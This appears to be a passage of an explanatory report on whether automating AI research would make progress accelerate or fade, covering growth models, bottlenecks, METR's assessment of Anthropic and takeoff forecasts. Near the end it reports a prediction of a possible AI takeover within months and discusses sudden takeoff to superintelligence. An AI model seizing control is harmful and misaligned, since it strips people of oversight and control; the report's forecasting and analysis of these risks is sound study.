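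The parts that AI has taken over tend to be the ones with the quickest feedback:

| Part of AI research | Who does it now | Typical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | Mostly AI, with people directing and reviewing | Tests, within minutes or hours |
| Making code run faster | AI does very well in tests | A timer, within minutes |
| Running experiments | AI agents, increasingly | A score, within hours or weeks |
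| Proposing ideas | People, and AI in some projects | Small trials, which may mislead about large models |
| Setting research priorities | People | Results after months or years, with no view of the alternatives |

Code also comes with a huge supply of demonstrations and tidy practice tasks. The tidiness seems to matter, since OpenAI's models do worse on its own employees' tasks.

Companies have demonstrations of how to choose research directions in their planning documents and years of internal discussion. A model trained on these might learn to choose about as well as the people who wrote them. To choose better, it would have to learn from the results of past decisions, and a lab makes only a few big ones each year. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" that could soon lead to major contributions by AI working alone, but no public evidence shows an AI choosing a lab's research programme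 better than its researchers do.

AI can make up for some of this without better judgement, by making experiments easier to set up. Suppose each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Testing ten ideas instead of one raises a researcher's chance of finding at least one that works from 10% to 65%. Trial and error replaces part of the skill of picking good ideas, and the experiment serves as the verifier. This works well for a change that a lab can try on a small model overnight, but it doesn't help a lab choose between two research programmes that would each need two years and most of the company's chips.

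## Would the loop accelerate or fade?

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mainly but not entirely because of AI. That rate could keep climbing or settle at its new level. Suppose a loop can supply its own training signal by separating its good changes from its bad ones. Better AI then does more research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. The loop speeds up only if the added research outweighs the added difficulty.

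### The growth model

Researchers usually study this question with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, and let *L* be the amount of research effort.

1. More researchers make faster progress, but they partly duplicate one another's work. The growth rate of *S* therefore rises with *L*^λ, where λ is below 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers bring 62% faster progress.
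2. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing by *S*^β allows for this, so the growth rate is proportional to *L*^λ / *S*^β. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder.
3. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. *L* then grows in proportion to *S*, and replacing one with the other gives

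growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of *S* takes four months. If β is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months. If β is 0.9, they take 4.6, 5.3 and 6.1 months.

The ratio *r* = λ/β is enough to tell which way a loop will go, and it is easier to estimate than λ or β alone. While software improves at a steady rate, *L*^λ / *S*^β stays constant, which means that

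*r* = (growth rate of *S*) / (growth rate of *L*)

This lets researchers estimate *r* from the years when people did all the research. If software improved faster than the research effort behind it grew, *r* is above 1 and an automated loop would accelerate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). All but the last come from Epoch AI:

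| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It divides a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which doesn't rule out a loop that fades. After allowing for gains that the estimates miss, such as new abilities, they put *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers behind the historical gains had more computing power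 every year, which wouldn't be true in a software-only loop.

Even a fading loop could be fast. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They think that is roughly as fast as AI has recently improved from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

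### What the simple model leaves out

The formula in step 3 assumes that progress depends only on research effort. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and economists disagree about how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the simpler version, labour substitutes easily for computing power. In the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour adds almost nothing without extra chips.

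Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, as they sometimes can. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

Some algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with two formulas for capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training:

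*C* = *A* × *T*

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is fixed at 100. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 makes the system ten times as capable under the first formula but has no effect under the second. The truth probably lies between the two. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for pre-training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an explanation that counts less against a software-only loop. Developers knew they would soon have more chips, so they looked for algorithms that suited a larger supply. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms and find them.

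The model also assumes that a million AI researchers can all do useful work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams that write the same paper have achieved no more than one. At any moment, the available tools for dividing up work and combining the results limit how many researchers can be useful. If that limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the simple model still holds. If it rises more slowly, the loop accelerates less or stops accelerating. Suppose the limit binds in the example above, where λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, and grows only with the square root of *S*. Then λ − β becomes 0.35 − 0.5, which is negative, so the loop fades.

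Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology. AI researchers can share code, notes and even identical memories, so replacing people with them could raise the limit a great deal in one jump. But today's copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied when extra agents stop helping, and he proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time.

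### How long is one trip round the loop?

When λ exceeds β, the formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time. In the example where the first doublings take 4, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months, all the later doublings also finish within 31 months of the start. Economists call this a singularity. Nobody expects progress to literally become infinite, but many treat the formula as a good guide to the period before physical limits constrain progress.

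Ord shows that the singularity comes from treating improvement as continuous. A real loop runs in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement in that period is finite, even if every system squares the ability of the one before.

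A singularity requires the rounds to shrink so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the total is finite, even a fixed gain per round is enough to produce a singularity.

Ord thinks the time between generations is unlikely to get close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and the gains would soon run out, while pre-training takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could train a system in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. Ord accepts that this could shorten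 the time between generations a lot before it reaches a minimum.

He thinks growth will probably accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then settle at a fast, steady rate before levelling off at some limit. Even at a steady rate, a system that improves by 50% in each month-long round gets about 130 times better in a year.

This also limits what we can learn from estimates of *r*. A value above 1 over the past few years is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord points out that an explosion depends on the whole future course of the loop, including how short the rounds can get.

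### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects each of these losses to grow as AI systems get more complicated. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's best argument is that as agents take over the work with a single clear score, people are left with the work agents do worst. An agent can spend the night lowering one error score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that improves its coding may damage its writing. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without causing damage elsewhere.

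Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design that Lambert cites, shows how much this matters. If AI does a share *p* of the work *N* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast. If it does the same 80% a thousand times as fast, research still goes less than five times as fast. Adding agents doesn't speed up the other 20%. Lambert observes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, that only some people gain more from 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AIs that manage agents to have the same trouble, because copies of a model tend to propose similar ideas.

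Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up rises as AI learns to do more of the work. If AI's share goes from 80% to 95%, the maximum goes from 5x to 20x. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop that would therefore advance in spurts, stalling when the parts AI can't yet do hold it back and speeding up again when AI learns to do them.

Lambert's case therefore depends on AI not learning to manage many goals at once or to come up with new approaches. METR's finding that models still do badly on tasks that call for judgement supports his case for now. The doubling at Anthropic counts somewhat against it but doesn't refute it, since a one-time shift to a steeper straight line would look the same so far.

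### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They ask whether a model that is one point better leads to another gain of at least one point, with no extra people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- **Return to research.** This is *r* again. They take it to be 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
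- **Response of capability.** Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **Response of research.** This is how much more research effort a company gets from a model that is one point better. Given the other two numbers, it has to be about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

One index point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive. The best available estimate of that gain is about 9%. It is based on staff reports of a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview and a rise of 16 index points since early 2025, when any gain was too small to detect. At 9%, each point brings about 0.6 of another, and each further gain is smaller, so the effect fades unless people or chips keep adding to it.

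This result is fragile. If *r* were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's reduced range, the loop would need a gain of less than 8% per point and would already be sustaining itself. If *r* were 0.5, it would need about 31%. Staff reports probably overstate the gain, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true figure could be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models seem to add more per point than earlier ones did. Staff have since informally reported a twelvefold gain. If the staff reports are accurate, the rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% mark if it took fewer than about seven points.

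In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call these estimates very loose and meant as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic after the paper came out. Ajeya Cotra used it to work out how much AI must be helping researchers:

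1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If the computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall. To allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If this matters as much as labour does, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Research labour therefore has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
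3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that it has grown about tenfold.

Tadepalli's figure of 3.5 was lower mainly because it left out training compute. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the squaring in step 2 magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If software used to supply half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would imply that labour had grown only 2.6-fold, while a speed-up of 3 would imply 25-fold growth. METR said neither speed-up would surprise it.

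Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports the view that the loop would fade. If research labour had to grow tenfold to double progress, most of the extra labour went into overcoming shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The acceleration can compound only if AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough to overcome both.

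Davidson went through the loop link by link on 12 November. He thinks METR's finding strengthens some links much more than others:

- **From better models to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful labour.
- **From more labour to more total research effort.** This one is somewhat stronger. Progress doubled even though the supply of chips wasn't growing any faster than before, which rules out the strictest views on computing bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, or a dependence on algorithms that need larger scale.
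- **From more research effort to better models.** Here he makes only a small change, because part of the speed-up came from new training methods that made progress easier.

The evidence for the second link is weaker than it looks if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers a larger share of its chips for experiments. A software-only loop couldn't keep increasing that share. Davidson himself concludes that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that.

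### Does imitation make takeoff gradual?

All these estimates come from systems that began by copying people. Byrnes thinks this copying is also why AI progress has been gradual. Without it, he thinks, takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) could be sudden.

A language model can do useful work long before it can do everything people do, because it starts with much of human skill. Imitation also tends to keep it near human level, because its examples don't go beyond that level. A system that learned without imitation would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did. For most of its development it would be worse than existing tools, so few people would pay attention to it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that once such a system could do impressive things that language models can't, superintelligence would be at most about 30 person-years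 of research away. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, put the gap at millions of person-years.

One of Byrnes's critics estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training curve that the system took about 25 hours to go from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to better than anyone.

The same critic replies that developers can mix imitation into any new method. An early version of Byrnes's learner would probably be weak, but if it could also draw on human text, companies would find it useful and start selling it. The new method would then pass through the human range publicly, perhaps over a year or two. The critic adds that programs using human games and rules of thumb played Go well for years before AlphaGo Zero. The critic also estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

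Byrnes argues that imitation would be a hindrance, because an imitator learns to repeat a strange claim instead of asking, as people do, whether it makes sense. He expects a system that mixes imitation with another method to do no better than today's language models.

Evidence from game-playing systems mostly supports the critic. AlphaGo Master began with human games and still became much stronger than the best human players, and AlphaStar did much better when training kept it close to human play. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which supports Byrnes. This evidence is inconclusive because none of these systems used a learning method as different from today's as the one he has in mind.

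Byrnes's sudden jump and Davidson's plan could both start with the discovery of a way to learn from as little data as a person needs. If automated researchers found such a method and it worked best without imitation, the past growth rates behind every estimate of *r* would be a poor guide to what happened next.

### The older dispute and the forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, had already been arguing about takeoff for years. In Yudkowsky's view, as *Foom & Doom 1* describes it, a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. One argument for this is that self-improvement has a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does. An AI that can improve only some parts of itself soon runs out of gains, while one that can improve slightly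 more of itself keeps improving. Yudkowsky's side also points to evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brains of apes produced a species that could do science.

Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, as ordinary tools do, and to become good at AI research at about the same time as at other work. He expected the leading systems to come from large, expensive projects, and he thought people could foresee takeoff by extending existing trends. He defined takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

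So far, events have gone as Christiano expected. The speed-up has come from some of the world's best-funded companies, and researchers can track it on a graph. One of his predictions from 2022 should soon be testable. He expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion.

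But a gradual takeoff can still be quick. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The *AI 2027* team has also moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which they define roughly as the point when a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

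| Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027 | About five months ahead of the scenario, by its authors' estimate |
| August 2025 | METR's survey: a 20% chance (experts) or 8% (skilled forecasters) that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, triples by 2029 | Progress has roughly doubled at one company, on a different measure |
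| May 2026 | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic: a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 | Open; METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*: a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Now expects one in 2027 |

Everyone on Lifland and colleagues' team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their main model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match METR's estimate.

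These forecasts add little to the evidence for acceleration, because METR's report influenced them more than anything else. The main model also has a poor recent record. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, so the same fault may still be there and could make the new dates too early or too late.
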